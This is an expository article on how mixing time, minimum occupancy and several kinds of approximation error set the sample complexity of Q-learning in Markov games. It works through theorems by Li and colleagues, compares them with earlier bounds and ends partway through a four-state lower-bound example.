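# How mixing time and approximation error set the sample complexity of Q-learning in Markov games

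## Markov games, Q-functions and mixing times

Q-learning learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. It keeps a table with one entry for every combination of situation and action, and after each step it corrects one entry using the reward received and the situation that followed. It doesn't need to know the rules by which the environment changes. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan described the method for a single decision-maker in a 1992 paper. A Markov game, or stochastic game, is the standard model for several decision-makers whose actions jointly affect one environment. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953.

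Early theory mainly showed that the table becomes correct if the algorithm runs forever. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that these results give little guidance on how much data a large problem needs. More recent theorems bound the number of observations after which the table is accurate enough. These bounds depend heavily on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades and on how much error the user will tolerate or cannot avoid.

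### The game and its equilibria

A discounted Markov game has a finite set of states, a finite set of players and, for each player, a finite set of actions. At every step, all players see the current state s and each chooses an action. The list of their choices is the joint action a. The state and joint action determine each player's reward and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If rewards never exceed 1, a player's total discounted reward is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

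A stationary policy assigns a probability to each action in each state and stays the same over time. A player's Q-function then answers a narrow question: what discounted reward can the player expect after taking a particular action now and following the policy from then on? In a game the definition comes in two versions. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, index the Q-function by the state and the player's own action, and average over what the others do:

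The Q-function Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) is player i's expected total discounted reward, with the reward at step t weighted by γ^t, when the game starts in state s and player i's first action is aᵢ.

Chen, Chi and colleagues index the Q-function by the state and the joint action of all players. With five players and ten actions each, this table has 100,000 entries per state, compared with 10 for a table indexed by the state and the player's own action. A player can fill in the joint-action table only by observing what everybody did.

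A player's best response is a policy that earns the most against the other players' fixed policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by switching alone. Every finite discounted game has at least one equilibrium, though it may require players to randomise.

Learners only approximate an equilibrium, and the Nash gap measures how close they come. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the sum, over players, of the value each could gain by switching alone to a best response. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the matcher shows heads 60 per cent of the time and the opponent 50 per cent, the matcher cannot improve, but the opponent could earn 0.2 per round on average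 by always showing tails. The Nash gap of a single round is therefore 0.2. If the game repeats forever with γ = 0.9 and the same strategies, the gap is 2. Chen, Chi and colleagues, among others, use the largest single gain instead of the sum, which for two players changes the figure by at most a factor of two at any given starting state.

### Why the effective horizon enters every bound

With only one player the game reduces to a Markov decision process, and there the mathematics is cleanest. Write Q* for the Q-function of the best possible policy. It satisfies a consistency condition: the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected worth of the best action in the next state. The right-hand side of that condition, read as a recipe for turning one table into another, is the Bellman operator T:

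T(Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where r(s, a) is the reward and E averages over the next state s′. Applying T to Q* returns Q*.

If two tables differ by at most D in any entry, applying T to both gives tables that differ by at most γD. The rewards are the same in both and cancel. The maxima over a′ differ by at most D, because changing every number in a list by at most D changes its maximum by at most D. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, and T then multiplies it by γ. This makes T a contraction. If one of the tables is Q*, which T leaves unchanged, each application of T multiplies the bound on the other table's distance from Q* by γ.

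After k applications, the error is at most γ^k times the initial error. It falls below ε once k reaches the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), times log(initial error/ε). Cutting the error to a hundredth of its initial value takes 44 applications at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

Q-learning cannot apply T exactly, since it does not know the transition probabilities. It makes do with the one transition it has just seen. After action a in state s has produced reward r and next state s′, the update is

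new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) · old Q(s, a) + η · ( r + γ · max over a′ of old Q(s′, a′) ),

and every other entry keeps its value. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. With an old entry of 5, a reward of 1, γ = 0.9, a best next entry of 6 and η = 0.1, the target is 6.4 and the entry rises to 5.14.

Sampling adds further powers of the effective horizon, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each round of updates shrinks the existing error by a factor of γ and adds a new error e. The total error then settles near e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ), so a final accuracy of ε allows a new error of only about (1 − γ)ε per round. Since the targets can vary by as much as 1/(1 − γ), averaging their noise down to that level takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples per table entry in each round. More careful proofs can give smaller bounds, but they all still depend on the effective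 horizon.

With several players there is a complication that no amount of averaging removes. Player i's Bellman operator contains an expectation over the other players' actions, so it depends on their policies. While those policies stand still, player i faces an ordinary decision process and the argument above goes through unchanged. Once they move, the table that player i is trying to reach moves as well. (For two players with exactly opposed interests, an operator that uses the value of a small matrix game instead of the maximum is again a contraction.)

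### The chain that the players generate

Q-learning updates an entry only when play visits it, so the order of visits matters. The behaviour policy chooses actions during data collection, and it may differ from the policy the learner is trying to find. If all players' behaviour policies are fixed, the visited states form a Markov chain, a random process in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next. The state-action pairs also form a Markov chain, called the induced chain. For one learner, *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026) gives the probability of moving from (s, a) to (s′, a′) as P(s′ | s, a) times the probability that the behaviour policy picks a′ in s′.

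If the chain can get from any pair to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle, it converges to a unique stationary distribution from any starting point. The stationary probability of a pair is its long-run share of the visits, and the smallest of these probabilities is the minimum occupancy, μ_min. In a run of T steps, the least visited pair receives about μ_min · T corrections, and the whole table is not accurate until that pair's entry is. Since the probabilities add up to one, μ_min is at most one divided by the number of pairs.

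*Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) defines the mixing time, t_mix, as the first time at which the chain is within 1/4 of its stationary distribution in total variation distance, from every starting state-action pair. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. The threshold of 1/4 is conventional. Every further t_mix steps at least halve the upper bound on the distance, so after ten mixing times the distance is below 1/1000.

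A chain with two states makes this concrete. At each step it switches to the other state with probability p and otherwise stays. By symmetry the stationary distribution gives each state 1/2. Let x be the probability of being in the starting state. One step later it is (1 − p)x + p(1 − x), and subtracting 1/2 shows that the deviation from 1/2 has shrunk by the factor 1 − 2p. The deviation starts at 1/2, so the total variation distance after t steps is

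(1/2) · |1 − 2p|^t.

For p = 0.05 this first drops to 1/4 or below at t = 7, and for p = 0.005 at t = 69. Both chains have the same stationary distribution and spend half their time in each state in the long run, but they behave very differently over short runs. The slower chain has a 0.71 probability of making no switch in 69 steps.

The cover time is a cruder measure. It is the number of steps within which the chain, from any start, has visited every pair with probability at least 1/2. For the two-state chain, counting states instead of pairs, it is 14 for p = 0.05 and 139 for p = 0.005. Li and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, the cover time is never more than t_mix/μ_min, which is 14 and 138 in these two cases. The cover time can also be far smaller than this bound. At p = 1 the chain alternates between the two states, so the distance stays at 1/2 and the mixing time is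 infinite, but the chain covers both states in one step. Q-learning can still succeed on such a chain, which is why some theorems use the cover time.

In a game, all these quantities depend on every player's policy. Suppose two players can each push or wait, and the state switches only if both push. Player 1 pushes half the time and player 2 one time in ten, so the state switches with probability p = 0.05. If player 2 instead pushes one time in a hundred, p falls to 0.005 and the mixing time of the states rises from 7 to 69. Player 1's policy has not changed, and each of its four state-action pairs still has stationary probability 1/4. The mixing time of these pairs is one step longer than that of the states in both cases. But player 1's data have become much more repetitive because of a change that player 1 may be unable to observe. Player 2's minimum occupancy has also fallen, from 0.05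 to 0.005.

For this reason, Gao and colleagues define a mixing time and a minimum occupancy for each player and each stretch of play with fixed policies, then use the worst player's values. If the policies change at every step, there is no single induced chain. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting data as a time-inhomogeneous chain, one whose transition probabilities change over time, and note that the usual arguments from a unique stationary distribution and fast mixing no longer apply directly. The same difficulty arises when a single learner adjusts the behaviour policy while learning. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) handles it by letting the contraction factor vary over time. As the minimum occupancy shrinks or the mixing time grows, this factor approaches one and progress stalls.

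### What a sample-complexity bound promises

For a chosen accuracy ε and failure probability δ, a typical theorem gives a number of transitions T after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every entry of the learned table lies within ε of the true Q-function. This bounds the largest error over all entries, which is stricter than bounding the average, because an average could hide a large error at a state that play rarely reaches. The number T is the sample complexity. It is an upper bound, so fewer transitions might suffice.

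Part of T usually grows like 1/ε² as the target error ε shrinks. The rest, called the burn-in, grows at most through logarithms of 1/ε.

Authors mostly state such results in the notation Õ(…), where the O hides a constant factor that does not depend on the problem and the tilde hides logarithms as well. In the main theorem of Li and colleagues the hidden logarithms are

log( (number of pairs) · T/δ ) · log( 1/((1 − γ)²ε) ).

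The first logarithmic factor arises because the proof must rule out unlucky averages at every pair and every time simultaneously. The chance of an unlucky average falls exponentially with the amount of data, so covering many more cases takes only logarithmically more data. The second factor comes from the contraction, which needs a logarithmic number of rounds to bring the initial error down to ε. These factors matter little when comparing growth rates, but their numerical values can be large. With 1,000 pairs, T = 10⁹, δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, they are about 32 and 11.5, so the tilde hides a factor of roughly 370. Greater certainty requires little extra data, since lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the first factor only from 32 to about 37.

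An accurate Q-function also does not guarantee an equilibrium. A player who picks the action with the highest estimated value from a table with error ε may lose up to 2ε at each step, which adds up to 2ε/(1 − γ) over the effective horizon, even if the other players keep their policies fixed. If they change their policies at the same time, the table's values are for policies they no longer use. Some theorems bound the error in the Q-function and others bound the Nash gap, so the ε in one kind of theorem cannot be treated as the ε in the other.

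### Four errors that share a name

Papers on learning in games use "approximation error" for several different things. They have different causes, and more data cures only one of them.

Estimation error, written ε in the previous paragraphs, is the largest gap between the learned Q-function and the one it is meant to estimate. It comes from finite, noisy, correlated data and goes to zero as the data accumulate, provided that play keeps visiting every pair and the learning rate is suitable.

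Exploration error exists only when there are other players. In the scheme Gao and colleagues analyse, each player usually follows a baseline policy but, with a small probability ρ, picks an action uniformly at random so that every entry of its Q-function gets updated. Each player therefore learns the Q-function for opponents who sometimes act at random, when it needs the one for their baseline policies. With four players and ρ = 0.05, at least one of a player's three opponents is exploring in 14 per cent of steps. A longer run does not remove this error, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong function more precise. Lowering ρ reduces the error but makes rarely chosen actions rarer still, which lowers μ_min and raises the sample complexity.

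Smoothing bias arises when players replace the exact best response with a softened one, usually softmax. Softmax plays each action with probability proportional to exp(q/τ), where q is the action's estimated worth and τ > 0 is the temperature. It is the exact best response when the player also earns a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy (a measure of randomness). With m actions the entropy is at most log m, so the player gives up at most τ log m of real payoff. Two players together therefore add at most 2τ log m to the Nash gap of a one-round game, or about 0.14 for two actions and τ = 0.1. Experiments in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) indicate that this bias is generally real rather than an artefact of the proof. Lowering τ shrinks the bias, but players then almost never choose the weaker actions, so their estimates of those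 actions' worth become less accurate.

Function-approximation error arises when the table is too large to store and the learner instead searches a restricted family of functions, such as weighted sums of a few chosen features. For example, if three states in a row have true values 0, 1 and 0, any straight line misses at least one of them by at least 1/2, no matter how much data the learner collects. Gao and colleagues warn that in a game, such a restriction may make the original equilibria unattainable, and they define a substitute in which each player's policy is a best response according to the restricted Q-functions.

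## The bound for one learner following one trajectory

A single learner that stores the full table and follows one long trajectory faces only estimation error. So does a player in a Markov game whose opponents never change their policies. If the learner's behaviour policy is also fixed, the data come from a single induced Markov chain, and the target is Q*. Researchers call this setting asynchronous Q-learning because each step updates only the table entry the trajectory has just visited.

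### Two theorems

Li, Wei and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state and action, that every table entry starts at zero, and that the induced chain has a finite mixing time. Write N for the number of state-action pairs. Their main theorem of 2020 provides constants c₀ and c₁, the same for every problem, with the following property. For any failure probability δ between 0 and 1 and any accuracy ε up to 1/(1 − γ), every entry lies within ε of Q* after T transitions, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

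T ≥ (c₀/μ_min) · [ 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(1 − γ) ] · log( N·T/δ ) · log( 1/((1 − γ)²ε) )

and the learning rate has the constant value

η = ( c₁ / log(N·T/δ) ) · min{ (1 − γ)⁴ε²/γ², 1/t_mix }.

The range of ε is wide enough, since a table that starts at zero can never be wrong by more than 1/(1 − γ). The theorem also bounds the expected largest error. With δ = ε(1 − γ), this is at most 2ε, because the error is at most 1/(1 − γ) when the guarantee fails, which adds at most ε to the expectation. The assumption about rewards is for convenience. Opponents who randomise make a player's reward vary for the same state and action, but its deviation from the mean is bounded and has mean zero given the pair, so the proof could treat it like the randomness of the next state.

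A year later Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, lowered the fifth power of the effective horizon to the fourth. Their theorem applies for γ ≥ 1/2 and ε ≤ 1, and the table may start anywhere between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). It uses the constant learning rate

η = c₁ · log³T / ( (1 − γ) · T · μ_min ), with 0 < c₁ ≤ 1,

and requires

T ≥ (c₂/μ_min) · log²( N·T/δ ) · max{ log³T/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), t_mix/(1 − γ) }.

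A maximum and a sum of two positive terms differ by at most a factor of two, so up to constants and logarithms the requirement is

1/( μ_min(1 − γ)⁴ε² ) + t_mix/( μ_min(1 − γ) ).

As of November 2026, Chen, Chi and colleagues still present this bound as the state of the art. Below, the accuracy term is the part containing ε, and the mixing term, or burn-in, is the part containing t_mix.

In an example with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and t_mix = 100, the chain visits 100 state-action pairs equally often, so μ_min = 0.01. Without constants and logarithms, the accuracy term is 10⁸ and the mixing term is 10⁵, about a thousandth of the total. The accuracy term of the 2020 theorem is 10⁹ for the same problem.

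### How earlier bounds treated slow chains

In older bounds, slow mixing increased the required number of samples far more. Li, Wei and colleagues list the main ones, and the table below evaluates them for the same example. For bounds that use the cover time, the table sets it to 10⁴, which is t_mix/μ_min and so about its maximum.

| Analysis | Learning rate | Bound, without constants and logarithms | Example |
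|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003 | 1/t | t_cover^(1/(1 − γ)) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 10⁴⁶ |
| Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003 | 1/t^ω, 1/2 < ω < 1 | ( t_cover^(1 + 3ω) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) )^(1/ω) + ( t_cover/(1 − γ) )^(1/(1 − ω)) | 10²⁵ for ω = 0.8 |
| Beck and Srikant, 2012 | constant | t_cover³ · N / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | 10²¹ |
| Qu and Wierman, 2020 | rescaled 1/t | t_mix / (μ_min²(1 − γ)⁵ε²) | 10¹³ |
| Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020 | constant | 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ)) | 10⁹ |
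| Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021 | constant | 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ)) | 10⁸ |

The 10⁴⁶ in the top row comes mostly from the learning rate. In a deterministic problem with one state and one action, each update multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 − γ). If the k-th update uses η = 1/k, the error after n updates is roughly n^(−(1 − γ)), and for γ = 0.9 it takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ updates to cut the error to a hundredth. With η = 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k), the product telescopes to 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), and the same reduction takes 990 updates. The 1/k schedule shrinks too fast for the contraction to reduce the error quickly, and the number of updates it needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon.

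Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour also analysed learning rates that fall more slowly, as 1/t^ω. This removes the exponential, but the exponent on the cover time is at least about 4.3 for any ω, and the dependence on accuracy becomes 1/ε^(2/ω), which is worse than 1/ε². Carolyn Beck and R. Srikant used a constant rate and recovered 1/ε², but their bound grows with the cube of the cover time and has an extra factor of N. In 2011 Mohammad Azar and colleagues had reached a bound of t_cover/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), but for a modified algorithm, speedy Q-learning, that needs twice the storage.

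Guannan Qu and Adam Wierman replaced the cover time with the mixing time, which multiplies 1/ε² in their bound. Under this bound, a chain that mixes ten times more slowly needs ten times as much data at every level of accuracy. Keeping only one transition every few mixing times, so that the retained transitions are nearly independent, would give a similar product. The 2020 theorem of Li, Wei and colleagues shows that the discarded transitions are also useful.

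### Slow mixing does not spoil the noise

To see why, follow what one update does to the error of the entry for (s, a). Let V(s′) be the largest entry of the current table in the next state s′, and V*(s′) the largest entry of Q* there. Then

new error = (1 − η) · old error + ηγ · [ V*(s′) − E V*(s′) ] + ηγ · [ V(s′) − V*(s′) ],

where E averages over the possible next states. The last bracket is error that the entry inherits from the next state. It is never larger than the largest error in the table, and the factor γ shrinks it. The middle bracket is noise, the difference between the next state that happened to occur and the average one.

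The noise has mean zero regardless of what happened before, because the distribution of the next state, P(s′ | s, a), depends only on the current state s and action a, however long ago the learner last visited that pair. The noise terms therefore form a martingale difference sequence. Li, Wei and colleagues prove the stronger result that the next states following successive visits to one pair are independent draws from the same distribution.

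The two-state chain that switches with probability p = 0.005 shows how much this matters. Estimating the share of time it spends in one state takes about 199 times as many steps as it would with independent draws, because successive observations are usually identical. But the accuracy of an estimate of the switching probability itself depends only on the number of visits to the state, because each visit is an independent trial. The noise in Q-learning is like the noise in this second estimate. Slow mixing still hurts, because the chain can stay away from a pair for a long time and then visit it many times in a row, but this affects only the timing of the corrections.

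### Windows long enough to visit everything

The proof deals with the uneven visits by cutting the trajectory into windows of length

L = 443 · (t_mix/μ_min) · log(4·N·T/δ).

A concentration inequality for Markov chains implies that, with high probability, every window contains at least half the expected number of visits to every pair. Each entry therefore receives at least n = ½ · μ_min · L corrections per window.

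After n corrections, the old content of an entry keeps a weight of (1 − η)^n. New targets make up the rest, and their inherited error is at most γ times the bound on the largest error from before. Leaving the noise aside, one window multiplies that bound by 1 − ρ, where

ρ = (1 − γ) · ( 1 − (1 − η)^n ).

As long as ηn is below 1, ρ is at least ½(1 − γ)ηn. Reducing the error by a factor F takes at most log(F)/ρ windows of L steps each. Since n = ½μ_min L, the total is at most

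4 · log(F) / ( (1 − γ) · η · μ_min ).

L has cancelled, and the mixing time with it. A slowly mixing chain needs longer windows, but longer windows contain proportionally more corrections.

The mixing time remains only in the condition that ηn stays below 1. Since n is t_mix times a constant and a logarithm, this caps the learning rate at about 1/t_mix. A higher rate would help little, because even a window that completely replaced an entry's content would shrink the error only by the factor γ, as one exact application of the Bellman operator does. The learner therefore still needs about 1/(1 − γ) windows, each about t_mix/μ_min steps long. The mixing term is the number of windows times their length.

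Chen, Chi and colleagues explain the same idea by comparing it with synchronous Q-learning, in which a simulator supplies a fresh transition for every state-action pair and the learner updates the whole table at once. Over a window of about t_mix/μ_min steps along the trajectory, the learner makes at least as much progress as it would in about t_mix synchronous rounds. One synchronous round therefore corresponds to about 1/μ_min steps, however slowly the chain mixes, provided the run is long enough to contain the windows.

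### The error floor

The noise limits how large the learning rate can be. With a constant learning rate η, each entry is a weighted average of its past targets, and a target's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − η with each later visit to that entry. The variance of this average settles at η/(2 − η) times the variance of a single target, about the same as for an equal-weight average of the most recent 2/η targets. A longer run doesn't reduce the noise any further, because older targets keep losing weight as new ones arrive.

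V* varies over a range of at most 1/(1 − γ), so the noise in one entry is about √η/(1 − γ), apart from a logarithm. Each entry also inherits the noise of the entries it refers to, discounted by γ per step, which adds up to another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The error therefore falls geometrically from window to window until it reaches a floor of about

√η / (1 − γ)².

Setting this error floor equal to ε gives η = (1 − γ)⁴ε², the expression that appears in the 2020 learning rate. Substituting it into the number of steps from the window argument gives the accuracy term, 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁵ε²). In the running example, η is about 10⁻⁶ and the time scale is 10⁹ steps. With η = 10⁻⁴, the table would settle a hundred times sooner, but the error floor would be 1 instead of 0.1.

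The fifth power comes from the pessimistic assumption that the noise is as large as possible at every step, which cannot happen. The total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most of order 1/(1 − γ)², and that variance is a discounted sum of the one-step variances along the trajectory. Averaged over the effective horizon, a one-step variance is of order 1/(1 − γ), although at a single state it may reach the order of 1/(1 − γ)². Li, Cai and colleagues follow the error through many steps of the recursion before bounding it, whereas earlier proofs replaced it with its largest entry at every step. They also use Freedman's inequality, which bounds the noise using its accumulated variance and requires only that the noise have mean zero given the past. They need this generality because they track the noise in the current table's values, which depend on earlier data.

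The error floor then drops to about √( η/(1 − γ)³ ). In the example, the learner can raise η to 10⁻⁵ and reach the same error of 0.1 in a tenth of the time. Plain Q-learning cannot improve on the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), but a variant with variance reduction can.

### Cover time in place of mixing time

The window argument only needs every window to contain a visit to every pair. A finite cover time ensures this with high probability, whether or not the chain mixes. By definition, the chain misses some pair during one cover time with probability at most 1/2. Because this holds wherever the chain starts, a window of m successive cover times misses some pair with probability at most 2^(−m). With m = log₂(T/δ), this is δ/T. A run of T steps contains at most T windows, so the probability that any of them misses a pair is at most δ.

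Li, Wei and colleagues obtain from this the requirement

T ≥ c₀ · t_cover/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) · log²( N·T/δ ) · log( 1/((1 − γ)²ε) ),

and the cap of 1/t_mix on the learning rate disappears. In exchange, the argument guarantees only one visit per window, where the mixing argument guarantees about half the expected number. The cover time therefore takes the place of 1/μ_min and multiplies 1/ε².

Which version is better depends on the chain. If the two-state chain always alternates, it never mixes and the mixing bound is useless, but the cover-time bound is 10⁷ for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. (Each state has one action, so the states are the state-action pairs.) With p = 0.005, the cover time is 139 and gives a bound of 1.4 × 10⁹, while the mixing version of the same theorem gives 2 × 10⁷ plus a mixing term of about 1,400. Li, Wei and colleagues also construct a chain that mostly stays where it is and seldom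 enters half of its states. Its cover time is as long as t_mix/μ_min, up to a logarithmic factor, so the mixing version is better in the worst case.

### Where the logarithms come from

The noise in an entry is a weighted sum of independent bounded terms. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that such a sum exceeds x times its typical size falls like exp(−2x²). To cover every pair and every possible number of visits up to T, the proof assigns each of the N·T cases a failure probability of δ/(N·T), which makes x² proportional to log(N·T/δ). The learning rate must shrink by the same factor to keep the floor at ε, which increases T. For N = 100, T = 10⁹ and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 29.9.

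**Initial error.** The factor F in the window argument is the initial error divided by the target ε. The initial error is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the proof adds a second factor of 1/(1 − γ) because it allows the error to feed back through the discounted sum. This gives F = 1/((1 − γ)²ε). In the example, F is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9. The second factor is an artefact of the proof, but removing it would only reduce the logarithm to 4.6.

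The distance to the stationary distribution falls geometrically, so getting it below δ takes at most 2 · t_mix · log(2/δ) steps. The probability that a stretch of t steps contains fewer than half the expected visits to some pair also falls exponentially in μ_min·t/t_mix. The window length therefore includes a logarithm of N·T/δ, which also enters the mixing term through the cap on η. If the distance fell only as 1/t, a failure probability of δ would require a factor of 1/δ instead of a logarithm.

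The notation hides large factors. In the example, t_mix/μ_min is 10⁴, but the proof multiplies this by a constant of 443 and a logarithm of about 31, which makes its window 1.4 × 10⁸ steps long.

**T on both sides.** The condition on T has T inside its own logarithm, so it is an inequality of the form T ≥ A · log(B·T), where B = N/δ and A collects everything else. Substituting repeatedly solves it. With c₀ = 1 the example has A = 6.9 × 10⁹ and B = 10⁴. Putting T = 10⁹ into the right-hand side gives 2.1 × 10¹¹, putting that in gives 2.4 × 10¹¹, and after this the value barely changes. There is also a general answer. Write T = A·x, so that the condition becomes x ≥ log(A·B) + log x. Since log x is always less than x/2, it is enough that x ≥ 2 · log(A·B), that is,

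T ≥ 2A · log(A·B).

This gives 4.4 × 10¹¹ in the example. Having T on both sides thus costs at most a small factor.

Three of the five logarithmic factors in the 2021 theorem are powers of log T. They come from the synchronous version of the proof by Li, Cai and colleagues. That proof sets aside the first T/log T rounds, treats only the last fraction (1 − γ)/log T of the updates as recent, and requires the combined weight of all older updates to fall below a power of 1/T. Each of these choices raises the learning rate by a factor of log T. A higher rate means more noise, so T has to grow in proportion.

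With all unspecified constants set to 1, the 2021 condition requires 1.1 × 10¹⁶ transitions in the running example, while the 2020 condition requires 2.4 × 10¹¹. With the same constants, the 2021 condition remains the more demanding until the effective horizon exceeds two million. The larger requirement probably comes from the proof rather than the algorithm, since the choices that produce the extra logarithms were made for convenience. But it means that the improvement from the fifth power to the fourth is an improvement in growth rate, and that the 10⁸ computed earlier does not predict how long an actual run would take.

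### Choosing the rate without knowing the mixing time

The learner must know ε, δ, T and t_mix in advance to set the 2020 learning rate, and the mixing time t_mix is hard to estimate from a single trajectory. The 2021 rate contains neither ε nor t_mix, but it still requires μ_min and the length of the run.

Li, Wei and colleagues remove these requirements with a schedule that the learner can compute from its own visit counts. It keeps an estimate m of the minimum occupancy. Until the trajectory has visited every pair, m is 1/N. Afterwards the learner compares m with the observed share of visits to the least visited pair and replaces it only if the two differ by a factor of three or more. The learning rate at step t is

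η_t = min{ 1, c · exp( ⌊ log( log t / ( m(1 − γ)γ²t ) ) ⌋ ) },

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down to an integer and c is a sufficiently large constant. Without the rounding the rate would fall smoothly, roughly like 1/t. With it, the rate stays constant for a while and then drops by a factor of e. Once the estimate m has settled, each plateau ends at between two and three times the step at which it began.

The constant-rate theorem applies on each plateau, with an accuracy that suits that plateau's rate. The error falls to the floor for that rate, then falls to the next floor after the rate drops. Since the guarantee holds at the end of a plateau, the learner reports the table it had when the rate last changed, not its current one.

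The schedule adapts to the mixing time without estimating it. Up to logarithmic factors, the rate at step t is about 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)t), which falls below the cap of 1/t_mix when t passes the mixing term, t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ)). Plateaus before this point may accomplish little, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them, but they last no longer than the burn-in that the constant-rate theorem requires anyway.

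This loosens the bound only slightly. The bound gains a factor of 1/γ², and the logarithm for the initial error becomes log( T/((1 − γ)²ε) ), because the proof has only a crude bound on the error at the start of each plateau. At T = 10⁹, the logarithm rises from 6.9 to 27.6. The learner still needs a value for c. The theorem requires c to exceed a multiple of c₀ and c₁, but the paper does not compute these constants, so in practice someone has to tune c.

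### When mixing outweighs accuracy

The accuracy and mixing terms of the 2021 bound are equal when

t_mix = 1/( (1 − γ)³ε² ).

The minimum occupancy cancels when the two terms are compared, because rare visits slow down both parts equally. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the accuracy and mixing terms of the 2021 bound are equal at t_mix = 10⁵, a thousand times the value in the running example. The 2020 bound has a larger accuracy term, so its two terms are equal at t_mix = 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), or 10⁶. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the terms of the 2021 bound are equal at t_mix = 10⁸. Slow mixing therefore matters less relative to the accuracy term when the horizon is longer or the accuracy target is stricter.

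With t_mix = 100 and γ = 0.9, the mixing term would dominate only for ε above 3.2, which is outside the range of the 2021 theorem. Within that range the accuracy term dominates, so reducing ε by a factor of ten multiplies the required data by a hundred. On a very slow chain with t_mix = 10⁷, the mixing term is 10¹⁰. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 then raises the accuracy term from 10⁸ to 10¹⁰, which only about doubles the total. The learner has to wait for the chain to mix in any case, and the data it collects in the meantime provide much of the extra accuracy.

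In the game where two players push or wait, the mixing time of player 1's state-action pairs rises from 8 to 70 when player 2 pushes one time in a hundred instead of one time in ten. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, player 1's mixing term rises from 320 to 2,800, but the accuracy term is 4 × 10⁶ in both cases, so the bound hardly changes. The older product bound of Qu and Wierman would rise almost ninefold. If player 2 is also learning, player 2's accuracy term grows from 2 × 10⁷ to 2 × 10⁸, in proportion to 1/μ_min.

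## A four-state example that shows which factors are unavoidable

We cannot tell from an upper bound alone whether the fourth power of the effective horizon comes from Q-learning or from the proof. In 2019, Martin Wainwright conjectured from numerical experiments that the fourth power is unavoidable for plain Q-learning. Li, Cai and colleagues proved this with a decision problem small enough that they could follow every table entry. They used synchronous Q-learning with a simulator, so slow mixing and rare visits do not affect the result.

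### The four states

| State | Actions | Reward per step | Next state | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | two, identical | 1 | 1 with probability p, otherwise 0 | 3/(4(1 − γ)) |
| 2 | one | 1 | 2 with probability p, otherwise 0 | 3/(4(1 − γ)) |
| 3 | one | 1 | 3 | 1/(1 − γ) |

The probability of staying is p = (4γ − 1)/(3γ). For γ = 0.9, the process leaves state 1 or 2 with probability 1/27 per step. The value of these states satisfies V* = 1 + γpV*, so V* = 1/(1 − γp), which is 7.5 when γ = 0.9.

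The theorem assumes γ ≥ 3/4, a table that starts at zero and a number of rounds n of at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ)². The learning rate may be any constant η, or 1/(1 + c(1 − γ)t) in round t with any c > 0. Whichever the learner picks, the same four states give

max over s of E[ (V_n(s) − V*(s))² ] ≥ c′ / ( (1 − γ)⁴ · n · log² n ),

where V_n(s) is the largest entry for state s after n rounds and c′ is a universal constant. A root-mean-square error of ε therefore takes about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) updates of each pair, up to logarithms. The theorem does not cover rates such as 1/t^ω, or learners that average their tables over time.

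### How the maximum creates a bias

The two actions in state 1 are equally good, but Q-learning estimates them separately from different samples. Suppose each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 0.1 too high in three cases out of four and 0.1 too low in the fourth, so on average it is 0.05 too high.

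Q-learning uses this larger number as the value of state 1 in the next targets for both actions. Let b be the average excess that fresh noise adds to the maximum, and B the overestimate that eventually builds up. The process stays in state 1 with probability p, and the discount shrinks what it carries over, so

B = γp·B + b, which gives B = b/(1 − γp) = 3b/(4(1 − γ)).

The feedback multiplies the excess by 7.5 for γ = 0.9 and by 75 for γ = 0.99.

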